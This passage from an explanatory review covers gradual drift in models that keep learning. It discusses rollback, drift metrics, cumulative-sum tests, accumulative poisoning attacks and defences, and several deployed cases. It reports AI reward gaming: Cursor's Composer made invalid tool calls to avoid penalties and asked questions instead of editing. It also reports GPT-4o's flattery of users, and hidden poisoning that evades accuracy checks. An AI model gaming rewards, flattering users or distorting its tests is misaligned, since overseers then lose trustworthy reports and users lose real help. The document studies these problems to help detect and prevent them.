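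Anchoring a model's internal workings has a similar problem. Researchers have found that in many language models, a single direction in the internal activations largely controls refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction rotated during training. Training on supplied answers rotated it more than training to match the original model did, yet the model trained on supplied answers complied with fewer harmful requests. When they removed the direction from Llama-3-8B after training it on supplied answers, its refusals largely persisted.

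Elcock and colleagues found that some behaviour partly returned to its original level late in training, while the internal representations kept moving away from the original. A behavioural test alone would have shown recovery and missed the growing drift that a measure of internal distance would have detected.

### Returning to a saved checkpoint

Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier one, as OpenAI did after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users. The operator doesn't need to know what went wrong, but loses everything the model has learned since the checkpoint. If drift grows by 0.01 a round and the operator rolls back whenever it reaches 0.5, each rollback loses 50 rounds of training, or about ten days if the model retrains every five hours. If drift goes unnoticed for 1,000 rounds, rolling back to the start loses about seven months of training.

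Choosing a checkpoint is difficult when drift is slow. After a single bad update, engineers can test saved versions to find the last good one. With steady drift, each version is slightly worse than the one before, so there is no clear point to return to. Engineers therefore need some old checkpoints as well as recent ones. Storage is rarely the obstacle. Four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, saved about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds ago, take up 112 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter.

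Drift also resumes after a rollback unless the operator removes its cause. An operator that has kept its training data can filter out the suspect part and retrain from the checkpoint, though it must repeat the computation. Filtering and retraining are much harder in federated learning, because the data never left the users' phones and the old updates were computed for models that the rollback discarded.

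SafeAnchor's extra training is a milder repair that keeps most of what the model has learned. In the three cases where the monitor triggered it, 200 steps raised the monitored score from 86.2 to 88.9 on average and lowered performance in the specialist fields by about 0.3 points. In the two cases that followed training on programming, Guo and colleagues also tried 800 steps, which raised the score to 89.2, still below the original 91.4, and lowered specialist performance by 1.4 points.

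## Measuring accumulated change in behaviour

To roll back or repair a model, its operators first have to notice that it has drifted. Whether they notice depends largely on which earlier version they compare it with. Suppose they accept any release that scores at most 5% lower than the last one on some test. Ten releases in a row can each use the full allowance, which leaves the score at

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

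of its original value. If they applied the same allowance to the first version, the second of those releases would already fail, at about 0.90.

Only a comparison with a fixed version shows how much the model's behaviour has changed in total. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful, because it shows which update caused a sudden change.

### Counting changed decisions

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of change for language models in use. Let $g_t(x)$ be the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The drift between consecutive versions is the share of requests on which the outcome changes:

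$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\big[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Operators estimate accumulated change in behaviour on a set of test requests that they reuse from one release to the next. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

The counterpart for accumulated drift compares each version with the first:

$$D_{0,t} = \Pr_x\big[g_0(x) \ne g_t(x)\big]$$

Adding up the differences between consecutive versions gives only an upper limit on the difference between the original model and the latest one. Suppose ten releases each change the outcome for 1% of requests. The tenth release differs from the original model on 10% of requests if each release affects different ones, but on none if the same 1% switches back and forth.

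As Abbas and colleagues point out, a change isn't necessarily a fault, and the measure misses changes in what an answer says. If a model answers a medical question correctly in one version and wrongly in the next, the measure records no change because the model answered both times. They therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. The measure also doesn't distinguish between the two directions of change. If 3% of requests go from refusal to answer and another 3% go from answer to refusal, it gives 6%, although the refusal rate hasn't moved. Counting the two directions separately is more informative for slow drift.

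Most chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so test results can differ between two runs even when the model has not changed. If a model has a 90% chance of refusing each test prompt, two runs of the same version will disagree on 18% of prompts on average. Operators can measure this background disagreement by running one version twice, or remove most of it by turning off random sampling during tests.

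### How much a safety test varies by chance

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and its operators test it on 200 of them. The standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. If each release lowers the true refusal rate by 1 point, the loss disappears in this noise every time, but after ten releases it adds up to 10 points.

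Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the noise, because prompts that give the same result twice no longer contribute to it. If $b$ of the $n$ prompts go from refusal to answer and $c$ go from answer to refusal, the measured loss is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

In the table, each release turns three refusals into answers and one answer into a refusal, on different prompts each time.

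| Compared with | Loss | Standard error, separate prompts | Standard error, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last version | 1 point | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
| First version, after ten releases | 10 points | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |

Testing neighbouring versions on the same prompts cuts the noise in the comparison to a third, but a loss of 1 point is still only as large as its standard error. The accumulated loss since the first version is more than three times its standard error. Using the same prompts reduces the noise less in that comparison because the results have changed on many more prompts.

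A larger test would also help the operators detect a 1-point loss in a single release. For that loss to equal three standard errors, they would need about 17,000 prompts per version if they used different prompts for each version, or about 1,800 if they used the same prompts for both.

### The cumulative-sum test

Factories have a similar problem when a machine slips slightly out of adjustment, and since the 1950s they have used a test that adds up small deviations. Let $y_t$ be the loss between one release and the next, divided by its standard error. The operators keep a running sum

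$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + y_t - k)$$

and raise an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from building up, and the zero stops a run of good results from hiding a later decline. A second sum, with the sign of $y_t$ reversed, catches shifts in the other direction. Engineers usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to catch, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation, often with $h = 5$.

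The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After seven measurements, the mean rises to about 56.5. None of the next eight measurements crosses the usual alarm limit for a single value, which is 65, or three standard deviations above the original mean. The running sum climbs from 1.6 to 5.9 over the first five of these measurements and raises the alarm on the fifth.

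The next table shows how many measurements each method needs on average. The figures for a quarter of a standard deviation come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a guide by the statistics software maker JMP. The others come from the textbook.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | Cumulative sum ($k$ = 0.5, $h$ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
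| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

In the refusal example, a loss of 1 point per release with a standard error of 1 point is a shift of one standard deviation. If the noise is independent from release to release, as it roughly is with new prompts each time, the cumulative sum raises an alarm after about ten releases, when the model has lost 10 points. A three-sigma limit on each change takes about 44 releases, by which time the refusal rate would have fallen from 90% to 46%. For a product updated every five hours, as Cursor's can be, the cumulative sum would take about two days and the three-sigma limit about nine. The three-sigma limit is slightly faster for large, sudden shifts, so engineers often run both.

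The sum also shows roughly when the drift began, which helps the operator choose a checkpoint to return to. The drift probably began after the sum was last at zero. In the textbook's example, this estimate put the start after the first measurement, which was six measurements too early, so going back that far would have discarded six good versions. After a repair, the operator can check that it worked by restarting the sum at $h/2$ instead of zero. This reduces the time needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 measurements to 6, and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

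Because of the allowance, the test takes longer to detect slower drift. If a model drifts by a quarter of a standard deviation per release, the alarm takes 139 releases on average, and the model in the example would have lost about 35 points by then. If the drift is even slower, a real alarm becomes hard to tell from the false ones that occur every 465 releases anyway. Testing changes between neighbouring versions therefore limits the rate of drift but not the total amount of drift.

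Operators can also limit the distance by defining $y_t$ as the loss since the first version. Suppose the model loses 0.25 points per release and the standard error of the comparison is 3 points. After six releases, the total loss exceeds the allowance of 1.5 points and the sum begins to grow. Ignoring noise, the sum passes the alarm threshold of 5 after 17 releases, when the model has lost only about 4 points. However, intended changes can also set off the alarm. Operators then have to choose a new baseline, and each new baseline permits more drift, as a moving anchor does.

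### Drift that doesn't affect the score

These tests all depend on drift showing up in what the operators measure. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed an attack that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until the last moment. It relies on the way one training step affects everything else the model does. A step on a batch of examples $S$, with learning rate η, changes the loss on test data by roughly

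$$-\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{test}} \cdot \nabla L_S$$

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During a quiet phase, the attacker alters the updates to keep the model accurate on ordinary data while making this product strongly negative for one future batch, the trigger batch. Learning from the trigger batch then damages the model's performance on almost everything else.

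Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs for 20,000 steps and then ran the quiet phase for 1,000 steps, during which accuracy fell from 83.4% to 82.1%. A single step on the trigger batch, which contained only unaltered photographs, then cut accuracy to 27.7%. An attack confined to one step lowered it only to 72.1%. The server clipped gradients to the same length in both cases.

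Comparing only accuracy against a fixed version would not have helped, because accuracy fell by a total of just 1.3 points before the collapse. The accumulated change was in how the model would respond to further training. An operator who tested every version before release would catch the collapse, but going back one version would restore a model that the same harmless batch could break again. The operator would have to return to a version from before the quiet phase.

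The attacker in that test could alter the gradients themselves. When it could only make faint changes to the training photographs, the final step lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, and by about 6 if it altered a tenth of the photographs in each batch. A clipping limit a hundred times stricter kept accuracy at 81.0% against the gradient attack, but strict clipping slows ordinary learning.

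Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, found that the poisoned photographs are easier to recognise using an old checkpoint. They give each incoming photograph to the current model and an earlier version, and measure the KL divergence between their predictions. The attacker designs the poison for the current model, so the predictions tend to differ more on poisoned photographs than on clean ones. The table gives the average divergence for two kinds of image network, by the number of passes through the training data between the two versions.

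| Passes back | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

With VGG-11, comparison with a recent checkpoint wrongly makes the clean photographs look more suspicious than the poisoned ones. The poisoned photographs stand out only in comparison with a much older checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues also found that comparison with a single fixed checkpoint, saved after the first pass, separated the two groups throughout training.

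Their defence uses such a checkpoint to find suspicious photographs and adjusts them to counteract the poison. On CIFAR-10, the defended model's accuracy started at 86.3% and was 77.3% after the trigger batch, compared with 50.4% with no defence. This was only slightly better than gradient clipping, which gave 75.1%. The test was also much shorter than the original attack. The defended models received only about three poisoned batches before the trigger, and these had already lowered accuracy by about 5 points, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform over a quiet phase of 1,000 steps.

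An attacker who knows about the check can limit how much the two versions disagree, but this weakens the attack. Under the strictest limit that Zhu and colleagues tried, the final drop on an undefended model shrank from 30 points to 5. Even clean data produces more disagreement as the model moves away from the checkpoint, so the defence raises its threshold with every batch to avoid flagging clean photographs. In this test, the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2.5 over 100 batches. A slower attacker might therefore be able to cause more disagreement without being flagged.

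### Measuring change in a language model's probabilities

Comparing a language model's predictions with those of an old checkpoint can also reveal change before its answers change. Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, and the probability a model assigns to the true one falls from 90% to 80%, 70%, 60% and then 40%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, a test of its answers detects the change only at the last step, although the probability has been falling from the start. Tracking probabilities might therefore give early warning of the sudden switches in *Layer of Truth*.

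In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer on three tasks in turn: classifying statements by central banks, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. After each task, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with those of the original version on a fixed set of texts held out from training.

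A score on the newest task can mislead. Training Gemma, the least stable of the three models, on science questions raised its science score by 0.6 points, but its average accuracy over all three tasks fell from 52.2% to 43.8%. Its divergence from the original model rose from 3.0 to 3.7, then to 8.0 after the arithmetic task.

Qwen, by contrast, finished with a divergence of 3.3 but was more accurate on average than when it started. Across the two task orders tested, models further from the original tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68. The correlation was −0.85 in the first order and only −0.29 in the reverse order, where it could easily have arisen by chance. Paula and colleagues conclude that operators can't yet use a particular divergence as a threshold for stepping in.

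### Validation by participants

In federated learning, participants can help test new models as well as train them. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), the server sends each new model to ten randomly chosen participants, together with about 20 recently accepted versions. Each participant tests them on its own private data and calculates how the error rate for every class changed from one version to the next. If the latest change is an outlier compared with the earlier ones, the participant votes to reject the new model. In the main tests, five votes were enough to reject a model.

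The server needs only the combined model, so the method works with secure aggregation, whereas keeping records on individual participants does not. The tests are also hard to evade because an attacker doesn't know what data the voters hold. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten characters, the method caught up to 100% of attempts to insert a backdoor and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of honest models. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 95% of attempts by attackers who had tuned their updates to pass the check on their own data.

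But all of these attacks inserted the whole backdoor with one large update, and the method is poorly suited to slow drift. Suppose the error rate for one class rises by 0.2 points in every round. After about 20 rounds, every change in the comparison window is close to 0.2 points, so the newest one looks normal. After 100 rounds, the error rate has risen by 20 points. An anomaly detector that retrains on its own traffic fails for the same reason.

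Andreina and colleagues leave out older models because early versions change more from round to round and would distort the comparison. The length of the window strongly affected detection in their tests. With ten earlier changes instead of 20, the method missed every attack on handwritten characters. With 30, the participants on their own missed up to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Adding a comparison with one fixed checkpoint would address slow drift without lengthening the window, but they did not test this.

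### How a test set wears out

A fixed set of prompts makes versions easy to compare, but it covers only a small part of what users ask. If a model passes all 200 prompts in a test, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The test will almost certainly not include rare backdoor phrases.

The test also becomes less informative when operators use it to steer training. Suppose a team trains ten candidate versions that all truly refuse 90% of harmful requests, and releases the one with the best score on 200 prompts. If the scores vary independently with a standard error of 2.1 points, the winner will score about 93.3% on average through luck alone, which would hide a real loss of 3 points. The effect is smaller when the candidates are closely related, because their scores are more alike. If the team builds the next candidates from the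 winner and selects them on the same prompts, the model can gradually come to refuse those prompts more reliably than other harmful requests.

Automatic repairs, such as the extra training that SafeAnchor's monitor triggers, can also restore the score more than the behaviour if the training examples closely resemble the test requests.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on two sets of prompts, a permanent one and a fresh one that reflects how requests have changed. The difference between the two scores can show how much less useful the permanent set has become, provided the operators also run the first version of the model on the fresh prompts. Suppose the first version refuses 90% of the prompts in both sets, while the current version refuses 89% of the permanent set and 80% of the fresh one. The permanent set then shows only 1 point of a 10-point loss. If the first version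 had also refused only 80% of the fresh prompts, the gap would mean that those prompts are harder, not that the model has changed. With 200 fresh prompts, the standard error of this comparison is at most about 3.5 points, so it can detect a loss of 10 points but not one of 2. Once the operators have used the fresh prompts to choose between versions or to repair the model, they need new ones for the next check.

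## Drift in language models that keep learning from use

Federated experiments usually involve an attacker and measure lost accuracy. In the best-documented cases from deployed language models, the model's behavior got worse without any attack. Of these cases, the training of Cursor's coding agent is closest to the long series of small update rounds that the theory describes.

### Two evasions in Cursor's Composer

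In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described Composer's five-hour update cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse.

Cursor tested the effect of training Composer 1.5 on user interactions by giving different versions of the model to different groups of users. With the training, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

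But Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. One involved tool calls, which it uses to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept it from being penalized for the failure. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other evasion, asking questions instead of making risky edits, was harder to recognise because asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous. But a quirk in the reward meant that the model always had an incentive to ask more, and its edits fell steeply. Staff caught the drop through monitoring.

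The published measures of success could have missed it. Suppose Composer handles 80 easy tasks, where 90% of its edits last, and 20 risky ones, where 40% do. Overall, 80 of its 100 edits last. If it asks a question on every risky task instead, 72 of 80 edits last, so the success rate rises from 80% to 90% while users get fewer lasting edits. (This assumes that Cursor counts only the edits the model actually makes.)

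Cursor's other model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and there the company wanted more silence. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

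so suggesting pays only when $p$ is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer bad ones. The push towards silence had a stopping point that the designers chose, whereas Composer's push towards questions had none. Speed makes such a difference matter quickly. Releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

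Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating riskier for the company but also harder to get away with, because cheating that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy people with real work to do. By their account, though, it was monitoring that revealed the missing edits.

A chain of updates also ends when the company changes the underlying model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same public checkpoint as Composer 2 and, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model trained on a new, larger base and doesn't mention the five-hour loop. A new base discards any drift in the old weights, but users can still influence the new model through its training data. Cursor says the training data for the earlier Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens recording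 developers' work with agents.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta has published more detail about a slower loop. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025. It trained the model to keep users engaged, mainly using a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences, and partly using signals such as whether users continued a conversation.

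In week-long comparisons with the previous version, seven of the eight public releases increased engagement, but version 12 reduced it by 2.9%. On conversations drawn from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, that figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They now watch for disagreement between the two figures and keep the preference rate below 65%, ideally around 60%.

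This rule limits each step but not the total. A 60% preference means odds of 1.5 to 1. If a single reward model judged every release and the odds multiplied, after eight releases they would be

$$1.5^8 \approx 25.6$$

to 1, so the reward model would prefer the last version to the original about 96% of the time. A model could move that far in the direction of a faulty reward without ever breaking the limit.

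Meta starts each version from the same Llama 3.1 checkpoint, which is a strong safeguard against drift because errors in one version's weights don't automatically pass to the next. But old behaviour can still return through the training data, which includes recent conversations with deployed versions and new responses sampled from a pool of models. The reference for the divergence penalty also changes, because it is an average of the initial checkpoint and later ones.

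Nie and colleagues also track superficial habits such as reply length, emojis and stock phrases, and check whether preferred replies contain more of them. This can reveal a faulty incentive before training amplifies it. As another precaution, they limit each character to 3% of the selected conversations.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o is useful evidence about what ordinary release tests miss, although it came from a single update rather than a long drift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

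Before release, the model did well on most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the test results and the users' response more weight than the experts' impressions, and released the model.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

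The change was large enough for people to notice within days. If the same shift had been spread over fifty small updates, users would have seen no sharp contrast with the week before. OpenAI describes its updates as new rounds of training on a pre-trained base model, so they are more like Meta's versions than Composer's checkpoints. The effect of a bad reward could still persist across these restarts, because each new round would apply the reward again.

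### A small model that trains every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used small models and simulated users to study what happens when a model is left to get steadily worse for months, which companies rarely allow. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Every night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, along with recent examples from earlier nights. This training changed only a small added set of weights (a LoRA adapter). The paper reports 127 runs, called "lives", lasting up to a year.

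Kongsilp first compared ways of choosing the attempts, running five 14-day lives for each. The score is the average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 held-out tasks.

| Who decides what the model learns | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

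Models that judged themselves learned quickly, then lost most of what they had learned. Those that judged themselves without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7. In a year-long test, models that were given the user's words before judging themselves peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61. Kongsilp also tried lowering the learning rate and freezing older adapters while training new ones. Scores still fell from around 50 on day 7 to between 26 and 38 on day 14.

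The comparison is imperfect because a model got a second try when a judge rejected its attempt, which could supply extra training examples, while models judged by the true outcome got no second tries. The lesson was also simple. The model mostly learned to complete a purchase, which it had done on only 19% of test tasks before training. A model that "collapsed" had largely stopped buying.

Kongsilp then built a separate judge that classified the user's reaction and stayed fixed throughout a life. The second version of this judge wrongly counted thanks as approval when users politely thanked the model for failed attempts, and three of five lives collapsed after the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second version.

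That kept four of five lives between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but their scores then declined. Based on the published averages, these four fell from about 56 on day 14 to 18 on day 60, or 0.8 points a night. That is less than half of one task on a 50-task test, so comparing each night's score with the previous night's would hardly have shown the decline. This is the closest the experiments came to slow drift. Kongsilp doesn't know why these models declined; only 2–10% of their lessons over the 60 days were failed attempts. A shortage of lessons is a possible cause, since they took in about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 for models that learned from true outcomes. But earlier models with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

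The early collapses have a clearer cause, which is learning from failed attempts. Of 20 lives with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything. Across 97 two-week lives, a higher share of failures among the lessons went with a lower final score (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp notes that part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model can produce only failures.

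Reading users correctly did not always keep the models from getting worse. Kongsilp also tested models in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service job where customers can't see whether the agent really made the change they asked for. Many sincerely thanked it for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the accepted conversations were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter models fell from 23% to 4%. Even training on true successes lowered it to 13%. Nearly three-quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, and the models got better at these but worse at others. Their success rate on phone support, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

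### Learning that didn't decay

Repeated training on a model's own experience can also work. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games without telling them the rules. After each batch of games, a model wrote notes on what it had learned. The researchers then trained it to play without the notes as it would have played with them, and had it play more games for the next round of training.

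Results improved from one round to the next. By the third, one model's answers on a game were about 30% shorter than at the start. The method also limited losses on an unrelated test of following instructions. Each round's teacher was the model from the start of that round, with the notes added. This moving anchor caused no visible decay over these few rounds. The feedback may explain the difference from Kongsilp's self-judging models, since a game gives accurate feedback, such as that the player has fallen into a hole, while a customer may be polite or mistaken.

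*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding how widely each part of a person's feedback should apply. Suppose a user corrects a factual error, asks for an analogy from the kitchen and then requests an unrelated poem. The correction changes the model's default behaviour, a second set of trained weights learns when an analogy would help, and the poem request leads to no update. The method also uses the original frozen model as a fixed anchor by penalising divergence from it.

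The method performed well on two collections of user feedback, but the model was trained on saved conversations rather than over a long series of releases. Sorting the feedback could keep one person's taste from becoming everyone's default. It offers less protection against false corrections, because the frozen model used to identify requirements may make the same mistake as the user.

### Whether drift would produce bad goals

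These experiments measure skill, but a more serious worry is that many small changes could make a capable system pursue aims its developers never intended. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned system, one that behaves as intended, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good results on fixed, imperfect tests.

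One argument for expecting drift towards misalignment is that alignment is a narrow target, so random changes are more likely to lead away from it than towards it. But Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned system that hides its aims from every test is also a narrow target. The argument therefore works only if there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, and nobody has established that.

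Their simplified model of training shows how corrections could make a test unreliable. Suppose the test adds a bias $b$ to the model's true alignment $a$, and training adjusts both until the reported score is 1. If a random change lowers $a$ from 1 to 0.9, training can restore the score by raising $a$ to 0.95 and $b$ to 0.05. After ten such changes, $a$ is 0.5 and the reported score is still 1. (These numbers simplify their model.) In their simulation, alignment stopped falling to zero when they penalized distorting the test. Distorting the test could carry a similar penalty in practice if the test relied on something the model also needed for its work.

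In another simulation, of 10,000 agents, selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. Alignment then fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps, although how fast it fell depended heavily on the initial mix of agents.

Clymer and colleagues' experiment on real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned two language models and then gave them dilemmas between following the law and preserving themselves. LLaMA-70B changed little. In gpt-4o-mini, misaligned answers increased and then decreased, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or describes a minor problem, though they leave open whether it might fit more powerful systems better.

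A commenter objected that damaging a model's fine-tuning should push it back towards its behaviour before fine-tuning, which might make it incoherent but wouldn't give it new goals. If developers reward an agent for completing tasks regardless of the consequences and it learns to do that, the commenter would call this the expected result of the reward rather than drift.

The objection is strong against random change, and Kongsilp's collapsed models fit it because they mostly stopped functioning. It is weaker against change driven by a steady incentive. Composer's questions and GPT-4o's flattery were coherent behaviour that the reward favoured. Whether to call that drift is partly a matter of definition, because the effects of a faulty reward applied in small steps can accumulate unnoticed, as those of an attacker's updates can. Neither case is evidence of a hidden long-term goal.

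### When learning continues after the safety tests

A 2026 post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that the risk depends on whether updates are bounded, meaning the model can't move arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and legible, meaning people can read what it has learned. An operator can read or delete a text file of notes, but changes to millions of weights are usually hard to read or selectively remove.

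The post describes several ways an agent's goals could change. Once an agent learns mainly on the job, its training rewards success at that job, and developers no longer choose every example. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent could learn similar habits. It might also think about conflicts between its values, such as helpfulness and honesty, settle on a simpler principle and save that conclusion. If copies of the agent share a memory, one copy's conclusion could then spread to others.

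An agent can drift even when what it learns is stored as readable text. If each of fifty notes slightly reduced how much confirmation the agent asks for before acting, a reviewer who read only the newest note each time might approve them all. With text, though, a reviewer can compare the whole file with the original. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could spread what it had learned without access to its weights.

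The same post describes possible benefits. Stored notes give overseers more to inspect, and developers could correct a new fault soon after it appeared. The post predicts that companies will probably not release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the public unless competition pushes them to.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) focuses mainly on safety tests. A test report describes the version tested, so if the model keeps learning, the report becomes less accurate with every update. The article's example is a coding assistant that refuses risky requests. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if no one attacks it.

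Malicious users are also satisfied when they get what they want, so their feedback rewards harmful answers. The people those answers hurt don't give feedback. More feedback of the same kind would strengthen the incentive to give harmful answers.

The article's proposed remedies include limiting how far a model may change before testers must examine it again, and keeping detailed logs of what it learned. The article also suggests separating the parts of a model that keep it safe from the parts that learn, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. In January 2026, it said that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was probably still far off. Cursor's loop falls between the two arrangements the article contrasts, because the model learns from live use but the company tests each version before release. Even so, the company could release 33 newer versions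 during an outside evaluator's week-long review.

### What carries over from federated learning

The distinction between bias and noise also applies to language models that keep learning from use. Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and needs large batches. Large batches reduce the noise but not any bias in the reward.

Robust aggregation gives little protection when the bias comes from the reward. In the earlier example, a tenth of the participants were biased by σ, which shifted the average by 0.1σ. A faulty reward might instead bias every session by 0.1σ. The average shifts by the same amount, but there are no outliers to discard, and the median shifts just as far. The defences all assume an honest majority, but a faulty reward biases honest users' sessions too.

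In federated learning, gradients from honest clients pull the model back towards what fits their data. In a product, other parts of the reward have to counteract drift, as GPT-4o's main reward did until OpenAI weakened its influence. Where nothing counteracts it, as with Composer's questions, the behaviour can keep changing until staff step in.

More of the older methods could help against deliberate manipulation if they were adapted. Products often pool users' reactions into shared rewards, so there is no separate update from each user to clip or compare. But the company usually holds the conversations, so it can limit how many come from one account. Suppose a round uses a million sessions, and 20 accounts supply 5,000 each, which together make up 10% of the total. A cap of 50 sessions per account would cut their share to about 0.1% and would hardly affect ordinary users who supply nine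 each. Meta's limit on popular characters is similar, though it doesn't restrict individual users.

The cap limits each account rather than each person, so an attacker with 2,000 accounts could supply 100,000 sessions without exceeding it. Lifetime caps have the same problem. Worker momentum would require the company to compute and store a separate average gradient for every account. Records of votes are easier to keep, but a group of honest users with unusual needs could look like a coordinated campaign.

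If an unwanted habit appears, a company's staff can look for the conversations in which it was rewarded, as far as privacy rules allow, and can score old data again with a corrected reward. Cursor could identify the incentive behind Composer's questions because it controlled the whole process. A federated server receives only updates from phones, so it can't inspect the examples behind them.

Anchoring carries over most directly to language models that keep learning from use, because it doesn't depend on who caused the change. SafeAnchor slowed the loss of safety in language models, and Meta's restarts from Llama 3.1 limit how much change can build up in the weights. Neither corrects a faulty reward, so the next round of training pushes the model in the same wrong direction.

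Measurement needs the most adaptation for language models. Researchers can count wrong labels in image experiments, but a flattering answer may be factually correct, and a clarifying question may be reasonable on its own. The fault is in how often the model flatters or asks questions, and in what circumstances. Composer's change was comparatively easy to see because software can count edits. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, so a new version could have looked good on the existing tests even when compared with a fixed older version.
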